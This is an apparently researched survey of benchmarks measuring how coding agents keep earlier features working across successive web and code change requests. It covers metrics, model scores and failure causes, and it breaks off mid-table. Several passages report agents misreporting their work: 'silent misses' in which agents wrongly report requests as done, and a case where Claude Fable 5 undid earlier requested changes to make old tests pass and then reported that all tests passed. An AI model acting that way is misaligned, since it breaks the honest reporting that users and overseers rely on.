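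The checks are sometimes wrong. Wu and colleagues compared a sample of verdicts with the joint ratings of an automatic rater and an AI model that could not see how the checks worked. In 12 of 63 failures (19%), both rated the site as passing. All 12 involved checks of the requested work, including four on image paths and one on visible text. Only 4.4% of the passes in the sample looked wrong. Because one mistaken failure is enough to fail a whole run, the true success rate is probably somewhat higher than the published one.

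Some checks also go beyond the request. In the 76 runs mentioned earlier, the model did all the requested work, and the site failed only on faults it already had. Many reviewers would call fixing those faults over-editing, though a perfectionist might expect the assistant to do it.

The restricted set-up may also lower the scores. The harness selects the code that the model sees and runs the site for it, whereas a coding agent would do both itself. To test agents, Wu and colleagues gave eight agent harnesses the complete task at the start, let each work in its own way, and checked only the finished site. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 62.5% of the checks, compared with 49.4% when the same model worked in stages. But it passed all 19 checks on only 0.5% of the tasks, and no agent did so on more than 0.75%.

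Giving the agents more freedom did not solve the problem, though the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The agents didn't have to keep earlier stages working, but they also didn't get the check reports that models in the staged version could use to repair their mistakes. The missing feedback may explain how an agent can pass more checks on average and still produce fewer perfect sites.

Badly formatted edits explain few of the failures, since 98.3% of failed runs had at least one edit applied. In a small trial on 20 tasks with GPT-5.5, switching to unified diffs or complete files made no clear difference to the score.

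Existing code seems to help a model more than it hinders it, so the low scores don't mean that modifying a site is harder than building one. Wu and colleagues rewrote 21 Change tasks to ask for the same final site from an empty project, with the same checks. The models scored about 12 points lower on these versions, on a 100-point scale. Most of the sites were simple and had no build step, so the result may not hold for large applications.

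A whole task is also much larger than most single requests. A request for one sort button is more comparable to a single stage, and the best models completed a little over 40% of the stages, with up to 12 turns for each. A failed stage can make the next one harder, so a fresh request on a working site might succeed more often. The benchmark also doesn't include the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which may do considerably better.

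### How much the harness matters

Wu and colleagues ran four of the agent harnesses with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which allows a comparison of the harness's effect with the model's. The table gives the share of checks passed:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 64.6% | 69.7% | 5.1 points |
| Goose | 61.9% | 69.2% | 7.3 points |
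| Aider | 57.6% | 60.8% | 3.1 points |
| opencode | 52.0% | 52.8% | 0.8 points |

GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every harness, though only barely in opencode. But Sonnet 4.6 in mini-swe-agent beat GPT-5.5 in either Aider or opencode. The companies' own harnesses, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 62.5% and 68.3% of the checks, and neither came first.

The researchers' main comparison used an average of eight component scores. Changing the harness moved this average by 8.1 points with Sonnet 4.6 and by 10.5 points with GPT-5.5, while changing the model moved it by 5.1 points. The harnesses had different limits on time and tokens, so some of their effect may come from how much work they allowed. The result also depends on which harnesses and models are compared. Across all seven harnesses that ran Sonnet 4.6, the average difference between pairs was 5.7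 points, close to the effect of changing the model. Comparing GPT-5.5 with a much weaker model would probably have shown a larger model effect. These results suggest that the harness can matter about as much as the choice between two strong models.

The experiment doesn't identify which features of a harness are responsible, but other results from the staged version suggest that the information it gives the model may matter. When the harness kept only the last five turns of the conversation, the share of checks passed fell by 9.4 points, although the model completed almost as many stages. Adding an instruction to leave unrelated behaviour alone raised the share by 7.8 points. Both changes affected the information the model had about the work it needed to protect, and a harness controls much of that information by choosing which files and messages to include.

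The effect of this instruction fits the earlier evidence on requests to preserve code, but it isn't yet clear that the instruction prevents regressions. The number of runs that broke an earlier state fell from 12 to 7 out of 99, which could easily be chance.

Screenshots, by contrast, did not help. Over 3,558 pairs of runs, models that accept images passed 0.3 percentage points fewer checks with screenshots than without, a difference well within chance. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 8.43 out of 10 both from the code alone and with a screenshot added. Wu and colleagues suspect that models mainly lack knowledge of which existing behaviour they must protect, and a screenshot doesn't supply it. A screenshot of the shop's page, for instance, doesn't show that the search box hides rows or that the form sends messages. An agent that can operate the page could find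 this out by typing and clicking before making the change, but none of these experiments tested whether agents that do so break less.

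## Do earlier features of a web application survive later requests?

Many people now ask an assistant to build a web application from scratch and then keep asking it to add features. A shop owner might start with a product page, add a basket the next day, and later want discount codes and a wish list. Every request after the first is an incremental modification task on code that the same assistant wrote.

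A benchmark of successive requests needs a rule for what happens after one fails. It can end the test or let the assistant continue with a faulty application, and this choice has a large effect on the scores.

### Stopping at the first failure

*Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) ends a project when the model fails the same task twice. It contains 50 projects of 20 tasks each, and every task builds on the ones before it. In a drawing program, for instance, the model first adds tools for drawing lines and rectangles, and later adds ways to move, rotate and zoom the shapes. A senior engineer needs four to eight hours for one project. Each task has three or four browser tests, and a model that fails them sees the error before its second attempt.

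The benchmark's pass@1 counts only the tasks that a model completes before its first failed attempt. A model that first fails on the sixth of 20 tasks scores 25%, even if it could have done the other 14. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 25.1%, based on the best of five runs.

This doesn't mean that the model fails three tasks out of four. Suppose it has the same chance $p$ of completing every task, independently of the others. The expected number of tasks before its first failure is then

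$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{20} = \frac{p\,(1 - p^{20})}{1 - p},$$

which is about 5 when $p = 0.84$. A model that gets 84% of tasks right would therefore score about 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's real success rate was probably somewhat lower than that, since choosing the best of five runs raises the score.

Researchers still use Web-Bench. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of simulated user feedback, runs it on newer tools such as Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Web-Bench's tasks are written for programmers and often specify the components, class names and sizes to use. An application owner who describes features in everyday words leaves many more decisions to the assistant.

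### When new code replaces old

*FronTalk* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lets the model continue to the next request regardless of how the last one turned out. It has 100 dialogues of ten requests each, based on real websites. In one, the user asks for a family blog with a comment section, then for "Like" buttons on the comments, then for a rotating selection of featured posts. An AI model plays the user and adapts each request to the current state of the website. A second model operates the website in a browser and carries out 3,676 checks. GPT-4o drafted the checks, and people edited nearly three quarters of them.

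The forgetting rate measures how much of the working functionality disappears by the end. Let $B_t$ be the number of checks for request $t$ that pass just after the model has built that feature, and $F_t$ the number of checks for the same request that pass in the final version. The tenth request is left out because nothing comes after it:

$$\text{forgetting rate} = 1 - \frac{F_1 + \dots + F_9}{B_1 + \dots + B_9}$$

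If 30 checks pass when the features are new and 24 pass at the end, the rate is $1 - 24/30 = 20\%$.

This rate measures net loss. If a model broke eight of those 30 features and accidentally repaired two others that had never worked, the rate would still be 20%, although 27% of the working features were lost. The rate can also be negative, as it was for one small model after the researchers added their repair method, AceCoder.

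With written requests, the rate ranged from 4.5% to 46.9% across 20 models from 2024 and 2025. The table covers half of these models. The middle columns give the share of all checks that the finished website passed, first when the model received all ten requests in one message and then when it received them one at a time.

| Model | All requests at once | One at a time | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
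| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% | 75.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 54.6% | 54.1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 68.0% | 57.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 67.0% | 62.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 51.4% | 56.0% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.5% | 45.5% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 24.7% | 34.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.4% | 28.9% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 44.5% | 33.2% | 46.9% |

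A low forgetting rate doesn't guarantee a good website, because a model that builds few working features has few to lose. GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a small model, had a forgetting rate of only 5.8%, but its finished websites passed just 18.2% of the checks.

Features are typically lost when several requests concern the same piece of code. On the shop's page, the owner might ask for a sort button above the table and later for a print button in the same place. The page could have both, but the model rewrites that part of it with only the print button. Wu, Xue and colleagues found that models often replace earlier work like this instead of fitting the new feature around it. Their benchmark takes the final website from the model's last reply, so some features may be missing simply because the model left them out of that reply, a mistake that rewriting whole files makes more likely.

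Part of the problem seems to be that the model loses track of earlier requests. Repeating all the earlier instructions with each new request cut GPT-4o's forgetting rate from 21.4% to 6.3%. The remaining losses suggest that keeping track of requests isn't always enough, and that the model also has to detect when new code conflicts with old.

Thirteen of the 20 models had higher pass rates when given all the requests at once, which rules out forgetting. The other seven did better with one request at a time. Working in steps gives a model less to do in each step, and that benefit can outweigh the harm from forgetting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate was 18 points higher when it worked in steps, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 32 points lower.

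Forgetting explains less than half of Claude Sonnet 4's loss. If it had kept everything it built, its score would have been roughly $45.5 / (1 - 0.228) \approx 59\%$, still far below 77.5%. Wu, Xue and colleagues found that this model also gets worse as the conversation grows longer, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro remain fairly stable. The comparison is mainly of theoretical interest, because few owners know all their requests at the start.

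Forgetting rates also depend on how the user communicates. When the simulated user drew sketches and annotated screenshots instead of writing, GPT-4o's forgetting rate was 8.0% instead of 21.4%, although its finished websites passed about as many checks. A team using the same model may therefore see a different rate in its own work.

### A score for users who lose patience

The EvoWeb benchmark, released in October 2026, tests newer models and gives them the tools of a coding agent. Nukrai and colleagues started from 32 descriptions of web applications, such as online shops, dashboards and forums. They added nine follow-up requests to each, adapted from features of real websites, which makes 320 requests including the original descriptions. The agent can read files, run commands and revise its work for up to 20 turns per request. It keeps its code and conversation from one request to the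 next, but does not see the benchmark's test results.

One application lets people share a page of links. Its sixth request is for a pin that moves a link to the top of its group, with unpinned links meant to "drop back" to where they used to sit. Like the other follow-up requests, it has five browser tests. Three test the new feature, for example by unpinning a link and checking its position. One tests whether the new feature works with an earlier one, in this case whether a reordered link also moves in the preview. The last repeats a test from an earlier request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs the tests in a browser and gives 1 for a pass, ½ for a partial pass and 0 for a failure. The request's score is the average.

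Nobody knows how many bad results a real user would tolerate, so Nukrai and colleagues run all ten requests and then calculate what different users would have seen. A user with tolerance $t$, between 0 and 1, continues as long as every request so far has scored at least $t$. Requests the user never reaches count as zero. The Grade is the average result over all tolerances.

Take an application with three requests that score 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0:

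| User's tolerance | Requests the user makes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | all three | $(0.8 + 0.6 + 1.0)/3 = 0.80$ |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | two, then gives up | $(0.8 + 0.6 + 0)/3 \approx 0.47$ |
| 0.8 to 1 | one, then gives up | $(0.8 + 0 + 0)/3 \approx 0.27$ |

The first band covers 60% of the tolerances and the others 20% each, so the Grade is

$$0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.47 + 0.2 \times 0.27 \approx 0.63.$$

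This lies between the score with a user who never stops (0.80) and the score with one who stops at the first imperfect result (0.27). There is also a shortcut. If $a_r$ is the score of request $r$ and $m_{r-1}$ is the lowest score before it, with $m_0 = 1$, then for $R$ requests

$$\text{Grade} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r\, m_{r-1}.$$

In the example, this is $(0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 1.0 \times 0.6)/3 \approx 0.63$ again.

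The shortcut shows that early mistakes lower the Grade much more than late ones. If one of ten requests scores 0.5 and the rest are perfect, the plain average is 0.95 wherever the weak request comes, but the Grade is 0.95 if it comes last and 0.50 if it comes first. That makes more sense for people trying out a new tool, who may leave after a poor start, than for a company that has already committed to an assistant and will ask for repairs. The even spread of tolerances is also a convention, not based on data from real users, so the two extreme scores are worth reading alongside the Grade.

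### How the models of 2026 scored

The last column of this table gives the share of requests after which the application crashed or reported an error while running.

| Model | User never stops | Grade | User stops at first imperfect result | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.897 | 0.694 | 0.208 | 0.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.854 | 0.684 | 0.164 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.848 | 0.622 | 0.133 | 1.3% |
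| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.859 | 0.608 | 0.132 | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.844 | 0.607 | 0.148 | 3.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.824 | 0.552 | 0.096 | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.787 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.765 | 0.512 | 0.132 | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 0.774 | 0.503 | 0.173 | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.743 | 0.488 | 0.084 | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.673 | 0.377 | 0.098 | 7.4% |
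| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.689 | 0.315 | 0.071 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.708 | 0.277 | 0.069 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.474 | 0.162 | 0.046 | 36.6% |

For the same applications, Claude Fable 5 earned about 90% of the available marks with a patient user and about 21% with a perfectionist. Its Grade of 0.694 therefore doesn't mean that 69% of its features worked.

The choice of rule can also change how the models rank. Qwen3.8 is ninth by Grade but second when the user stops at the first imperfect result. Claude Fable 5 comes first under every rule, though its lead over Kimi K3 in Grade is too small to be meaningful. Repeated runs of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied by about 0.025, far more than that lead.

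A model's price does not predict its Grade well. Ten requests cost $14.40 with Claude Fable 5 and $4.17 with Kimi K3, which earned almost as high a Grade. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a Grade of 0.512 for 12 cents.

Impossible tests lowered every model's scores on EDIT-Bench, but they have very little effect on scores here, because every test received full marks in at least two runs of the five strongest models. The choice of judge has a larger effect. When Nukrai and colleagues regraded eight of the models with three other judges, the average Grade fell from 0.579 to as low as 0.457, but the order of the models barely changed. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the absolute scores.

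EvoWeb does not include the newest models. On Vals AI's Vibe Code Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 83.52%, and no model consistently passes every test. But models in that benchmark build a complete application from a single specification, so it doesn't test whether features survive later requests.

### Combining features is the hardest part

Nukrai and colleagues also calculated a separate Grade for each kind of test, using eight of the models. The average was 0.58 for earlier features, 0.55 for new ones and 0.51 for combinations of the two. Each of the eight models scored highest on earlier features and lowest on combinations.

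Old features score higher than new ones, but they don't necessarily improve over time. The repeated tests include some for the original application, which may be easier to build than the later additions, and the agent has had more time to repair old features. The result does show that keeping old features working was not the models' main weakness.

The AI judge's scores probably understate the weakness in combining features, because the judge seems to mark combinations slightly too high. Nukrai and colleagues had people review 100 tests of new features and 100 tests of combinations. For new features, the average mark was 0.775 from people and 0.770 from the judge. For combinations, it was 0.720 from people and 0.770 from the judge.

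The redrawing sort in the shop example is one such failure, and an owner who tests the sort and the search separately will miss it. Among the last three requests for each application, those that relied on more earlier features also scored lower, so these failures matter more as an application grows.

The reasons for failure differ between strong and weak models. Claude Sonnet 5 sorted the failed tests of four Claude models by cause. The table converts the published percentages into failures per 1,000 tests:

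| Cause | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data, page or control | 20 | 29 | 32 | 103 |
| Wrong value or result | 18 | 16 | 24 | 48 |
| Wrong appearance or label | 15 | 22 | 27 | 32 |
| Application crashes or won't build | 2 | 23 | 26 | 45 |
| Change not shown everywhere | 7 | 10 | 12 | 40 |
| Control doesn't respond | 9 | 10 | 11 | 28 |
| Other | 13 | 24 | 18 | 33 |
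| All failures | 84 | 134 | 151 | 331 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 often gives every page its own copy of the data. If the shop were built this way, a product added on the stock page would never appear in the basket. The code for each page might look fine, and the fault would show up only when a later request connected the two pages.

Claude Fable 5 has 50 fewer failures per 1,000 tests than Claude Opus 4.8, and fewer crashes account for 21 of that difference. But it produces about as many wrong values, which are harder to notice than crashes. An owner who uses Fable 5 therefore has fewer faults to find but needs to look more carefully.

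Crashes become more common as requests accumulate. Most models almost always leave an application that builds, but it may still fail when it runs. Qwen3.5 35B's applications failed to build after only 2.5% of requests but had runtime errors after 36.6%. Part of the increase in crashes may arise because the benchmark counts an unfixed error again after every later request. The rate could therefore rise even if new errors appeared at a steady pace.

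### When is a failed check a regression?

When an old feature fails a test, a later request may have broken it, or it may never have worked. Wu and colleagues also faced this second possibility with the existing websites in *ProductWebBench*.

EvoWeb has the earlier verdict for every repeated test, so Nukrai and colleagues could compare the two. They pooled the results of all the models:

| Verdict when the feature was new | Later: pass | Later: partial | Later: fail |
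|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 94.8% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Partial | 21.3% | 58.6% | 20.1% |
| Fail | 21.0% | 8.1% | 71.0% |

About 5% of the tests that had passed no longer passed in full. A fifth of the features that had failed worked later, because the agent repaired them while working on something else.

At these rates, regressions can easily be a minority of the failures. Suppose 80 of 100 features pass their test when new and 20 fail. Later, about three of the 80 fail outright, and about 14 of the 20 still fail. A team that looked only at the later results would see 17 broken features and might blame recent edits for all of them, when 14 had never worked. To identify the regressions, the team has to run each feature's test when the feature is new and keep the result.

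Even the 5% may be too high. The judge agreed exactly with people on 88% of the repeated tests in the human review, and a feature that it passed by mistake is likely to look like a regression when the judge retests it. FronTalk's judge agreed with people less often, about 80% of the time, but its mistakes distort the forgetting rate less because that rate compares two totals, and random errors in one tend to cancel those in the other.

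The newer models probably forget less than the 20 in FronTalk, 18 of which had a forgetting rate above 5.2%. But the newer models also had an agent's tools, which let them inspect the existing code and run the application. The tests differ too. EvoWeb repeats only one old test after each request, sometimes soon after the feature was built, while FronTalk repeats all of them at the end. The two benchmarks can't separate these effects, so they don't show that forgetting has almost disappeared.

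### Rechecking everything at the end

*WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a third benchmark, Webdev-Bench, which has 40 tasks with four or five requests each, for a total of 188 requests. Twenty tasks start from a written description, nine from a screenshot and 11 from an existing project. After each request, a simulated user reviews the result and can send it back with a complaint, for up to three attempts. At the end, an AI agent checks the complete application by operating it and grading 1,125 hidden checklist items from 0 to 3.

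A request counts as satisfied only if all its items, usually about six, get the top grade. In one task, a price calculator had to show $344.31 but displayed "$344.3099999999992724", so the whole request failed. Not every owner would mind such a small fault, so this is a strict standard.

Some checklist items test whether removed content stays removed, rather than whether a feature survives. In one task, the user asks the AI to remove investors' names and the amount they invested from a company's website. Three requests later, the checklist includes a test for whether they have come back. Removed content that reappears, such as an old discount banner, can harm a site's owner as much as a missing button.

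The first three columns of results give the average share of requests that each model satisfied. The last two give the share of checklist items with the top grade.

| Model | All tasks | From an existing project | From a description | Items on functions | Items on earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebCoder-27B | 72.8% | 89.1% | 70.0% | 84.8% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.1% | 79.5% | 60.0% | 83.6% | 83.3% |
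| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.8% | 89.1% | 57.3% | 79.2% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.6% | 71.8% | 55.0% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 58.2% | 61.3% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 | 53.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% | 81.4% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.0% | 55.0% | 55.3% | 75.2% | 75.9% |

The items on earlier behaviour were no harder than the items on functions, much as in EvoWeb. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the top grade on 16.7% of the items on earlier behaviour, but the share that it got right at first and later broke is unknown. Some of these items check whether the model ever removed something it was asked to remove, and the benchmark publishes no separate verdict from the time of the original request.

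Five of the seven models did better on existing projects than on applications they built from a description. This fits the finding from *ProductWebBench* that existing code helps more than it hinders. But the two groups here contain different tasks, and nine of the 11 existing projects begin with repairing a planted fault, which may be easier than adding a feature.

WebCoder-27B's first place is less secure than the table suggests. Dou and colleagues trained the model themselves from Qwen3.8-27B, partly on similar series of requests. People who compared its finished applications with those of Claude Opus 4.8 preferred WebCoder's in 15 of the 40 tasks and Opus 4.8's in ten, and called the other 15 a tie. A difference of five tasks could easily be chance. The comparison with Qwen3.8-27B is more useful because WebCoder was built from that model. The additional training raised the share of satisfied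 requests by eight percentage points overall and by nearly 13 on applications built from a description, but made no difference on existing projects, where Qwen3.8-27B already satisfied 89.1%.

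## Why does reliability fall over a long series of requests?

Coding agents complete about 95% of individual requests when they start from sound code. When they carry out 20 requests in a row and nobody checks the results, only about half of the projects end with everything working. Cuadron and Gupta measured this in November 2026 with BOBA-Bench, whose series are twice as long as the ten-request series in FronTalk and EvoWeb. The two researchers also ran experiments to find out why the series fail.

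### Twenty requests without feedback

BOBA-Bench contains 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta made each request by grouping a project's successive changes until the group altered both the program and its tests. The typical request needs changes to 73 lines in three files. The projects are small, with a median of about 1,200 lines of code at the start of a chain.

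Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each request's description from the tests the developers had added, without access to their code. Those tests became the hidden tests. Models from three companies had to agree that each description gave enough information to pass these tests, and the developers' own code had to pass at every step. These checks guard against impossible tests like the ones in EDIT-Bench, although no person has yet reviewed the descriptions.

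The agent receives each request in a new conversation. It can see the code as its earlier work left it, but it doesn't remember the earlier requests or know that more will follow. After each submission, a grader runs hidden tests for the new request and for all earlier behaviour that should still work. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows even if the last one failed. This is similar to a shop owner sending a new request every day without ever trying the shop's web page.

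Ten models attempted every chain of requests eight times. "Complete" means the project passes every test after the last request. "Never broken" also requires that each request succeeded on the first try and that no previously passing test failed.

| Model | Chains complete | Chains never broken | Chains where a working test broke | Requests complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
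| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |

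The last column uses only the first attempt at each chain. The seven models from GPT-6 Astra to Kimi K3 are too close together to rank with much confidence.

### Three success rates for the same agents

On the benchmark, agents complete about 95% of single requests when all the earlier work is correct. In chains of requests, they complete 66% to 84% of the requests, depending on the model. On average, 51% of chains are complete at the end.

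Most of the gap between the first two figures comes from how the benchmark counts completed requests, not from a loss of ability. A request is complete only if the agent also repairs any earlier request that is still failing. Suppose an agent misses the fifth of 20 requests, never repairs it, and gets the other 19 right. The benchmark counts requests 5 to 20 as incomplete, so the agent scores 4 out of 20, or 20%, although 19 of the 20 features work.

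Failures often persist from one request to the next. Of the 55,545 requests graded in the first attempts, 73.0% left the project with no failing test, 18.3% introduced no new failure but left an old one in place, and 8.6% introduced a new failure.

The 51% figure is also strict, because one failing test anywhere makes the whole chain count as incomplete. An incomplete project may still do nearly everything the owner asked for, but the owner doesn't know which part is broken.

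### How small failure rates add up

Suppose an agent has the same chance $h$ of failing at each request, either by missing the new behaviour or by breaking something old. The chance of getting through $n$ requests without any failure is $(1-h)^n$. In chains where nothing had gone wrong yet, the ten models failed at about 3% to 6% of requests. For 20 requests, those rates give

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.94^{20} \approx 0.29.$$

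The predicted share of chains that remain unbroken is between 29% and 54%, which is close to what happened. The table shows the share of first attempts still unbroken after 5, 10, 15 and 20 requests. The last column is Cuadron and Gupta's prediction from each model's average failure rate.

| Model | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 | Predicted after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 75.4% | 66.4% | 55.7% | 56.8% |
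| GPT-6 Astra | 84.3% | 67.1% | 51.1% | 36.1% | 39.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.8% | 57.5% | 43.2% | 32.9% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.6% | 52.5% | 40.7% | 27.5% | 28.7% |

Most of the decline therefore needs no special explanation. An agent that is just as good at the twentieth request as at the first will still have a broken project more often by then, because it has had more chances to break it. To keep 90% of 20-request chains unbroken, an agent would need a failure rate of about

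$$1 - 0.9^{1/20} \approx 0.5\%$$

per request, roughly six to twelve times lower than the rates of these models.

The failure rate rises over the series. Claude Opus 5.5 failed at 1.9% of the first five requests and 3.5% of the last five, and GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. This suggests that later requests are somewhat harder, perhaps because there is more existing behaviour to break. The rates cover only chains with no earlier failure, which are presumably the easier ones, so without that added difficulty we would expect the rates to fall.

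The calculation also treats all requests as equally difficult, which they aren't. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% expected by chance. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 46 of the 280 chains, and no model completed 44 others. If the failures had been independent, fewer than one chain would have landed in either group. A team's success rate could therefore be far above or below 51%, depending on what it asks for.

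The formula predicts the share of chains that never break. This is lower than the share that pass every test at the end, because agents sometimes repair old failures while working on something else. Of the 1,697 chains that broke at some point in the first attempts, 360 passed every test at the end. But only 27% of the tests that failed ever passed again, usually within one or two requests, so a mistake that lasts longer than that is likely to stay.

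### Is the agent's own code to blame?

A chain of requests could go wrong because AI-written code is hard to build on, even when it works. Or the code may be a good enough base until it contains an unnoticed mistake. Cuadron and Gupta tested the two explanations separately.

One test of the first explanation had each model attempt the same request starting from the developers' code and from its own code for all the earlier requests. To produce its own code, the model had retried the earlier requests until every hidden test passed. Across eleven models, the success rate was on average about one percentage point lower when models started from their own code. The differences ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, and only Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 did clearly worse. The gap did not grow steadily as the number of earlier requests rose from four to 14.

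This comparison probably makes the agents look slightly better than they are. It includes only the places in a chain that a model could reach with fully working code, and each model reached no such place in 40 to 64 of the 140 projects. Agent-written code might be a worse base for further changes in those harder projects. The result is still strong evidence that working code from an agent doesn't quickly become impossible to extend.

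For the second test, they looked at the request that followed a silent miss, where the agent had wrongly reported its work as done. They counted only failures of that next request's own tests, so that no mistake was counted twice. The last column of the table comes from a further check, in which the model attempted the same requests starting from the developers' correct code.

| Model | Next request fails after a verified success | Next request fails after a silent miss | Same requests fail from developers' code |
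|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% | 30.4% | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not tested |

The failure rate was about 18 percentage points higher on average after a silent miss, partly because difficult requests tend to come together. When the comparison used the same requests, the increase was about 9 points for Claude Fable 5, which could be due to chance. It was 15 points for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, both too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

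Each chain ran in one long conversation, so the failures could also have happened because the conversation became too long or confusing. That seems unlikely, because three of the models did no better when they started a new conversation with the same broken code.

The harm from an unnoticed failure was about as large when the next request didn't touch the code for the missed request, at 14 to 26 points for the three models with the extra check. It should have been smaller if agents failed because they built directly on faulty code. The estimates are imprecise, and the two sets of runs differed in other ways, such as the reasoning settings for two of the models. Still, the experiment shows more clearly that unnoticed failures do harm than how they do it.

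In the main runs, agents also did worse as failures accumulated. Averaged over the ten models, they passed the next request 93.5% of the time when no earlier request was failing, 88.3% with one failing, 82.4% with two, and 73.6% with three or more. The drop for a single failure is much smaller than 18 points, probably because this average includes requests that came long after the mistake. These figures also don't isolate the effect of earlier failures, since projects with several failures tend to be harder.

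### What goes wrong

Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 Sol label the cause of all 4,787 new failures in the first attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 then reran the 1,733 cases in which the first model suspected a faulty test or gave no cause. Combining their verdicts gives these approximate shares:

| Cause | Share of new failures |
|---|---|
| The agent broke existing behaviour | 31% |
| It left out part of the request | 18% |
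| The hidden test was too strict or contradicted the request | 17% |
| It implemented the wrong logic | 14% |
| The new code was never reached | 11% |
| Other or unclear | 10% |

The labels are rough, since two AI judges agreed on the cause only 55% of the time in an earlier check. The share of regressions is more certain because the test records alone give a similar figure. Because of the faulty tests, the true completion rate is probably somewhat above 51%.

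Regressions are even more common among first failures, accounting for 44% of them according to the test records. In 85% of those cases, the agent broke something it had built for an earlier request, typically about three requests back. In 38.5% of all first failures, the new feature passed its tests and only old behaviour broke, so an owner who tried only the new feature would have accepted the work.

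In one chain, GPT-5.6 Sol first added three decorators, which are markers that programmers can attach to a function to turn it into a command. Two of them had to work on their own. The next request was for all three to work together on one function. The agent looked through the project's history for older behaviour to preserve and saw that the decorators had arrived in the latest change. It had made that change itself but could not remember doing so. It concluded that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned the decorators. The combination worked, but the two decorators no longer worked on their own, and they stayed broken for the rest of the chain.

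In another chain, Claude Fable 5 only had to add one new function. Two old tests in the project were already failing because an earlier request had deliberately changed the format they checked. The agent treated the failures as a bug and changed the format back, which undid part of two earlier requests. It then reported that all 87 tests passed. Over-editing like this can break a working feature, although the benchmark helped cause it by hiding the updated tests. In a well-kept project, a developer would have updated the old tests along with the format.

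Keeping the tests for earlier requests in the project helps. When Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had access to these tests, their success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points, whether they built on their own code or the developers'. The tests help the agent notice when it breaks something and show it names and conventions that the next request relies on without explaining.

Remembering the earlier requests may help even more. Claude Fable 5 completed all 20 requests without a failure in 65.7% of chains when each chain was one continuous conversation, but in only 36.4% on the first attempt when each request started a new conversation. GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did better in one conversation, by 11 to 16 points. The two sets of runs differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. But it is consistent with the two cases above and with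 FronTalk's finding that repeating earlier instructions greatly reduced GPT-4o's forgetting.

The agents tested their work before almost every submission, but a clean run of their tests barely lowered the chance of a miss.

### Would a different harness help?

mini-swe-agent is a simple harness, so a more elaborate one might be expected to prevent some of these failures. Cuadron and Gupta ran four models in three other harnesses on 58 of the chains. The table gives the number of chains complete at the end:

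| Model | mini-swe-agent | Codex CLI | OpenHands SDK | pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
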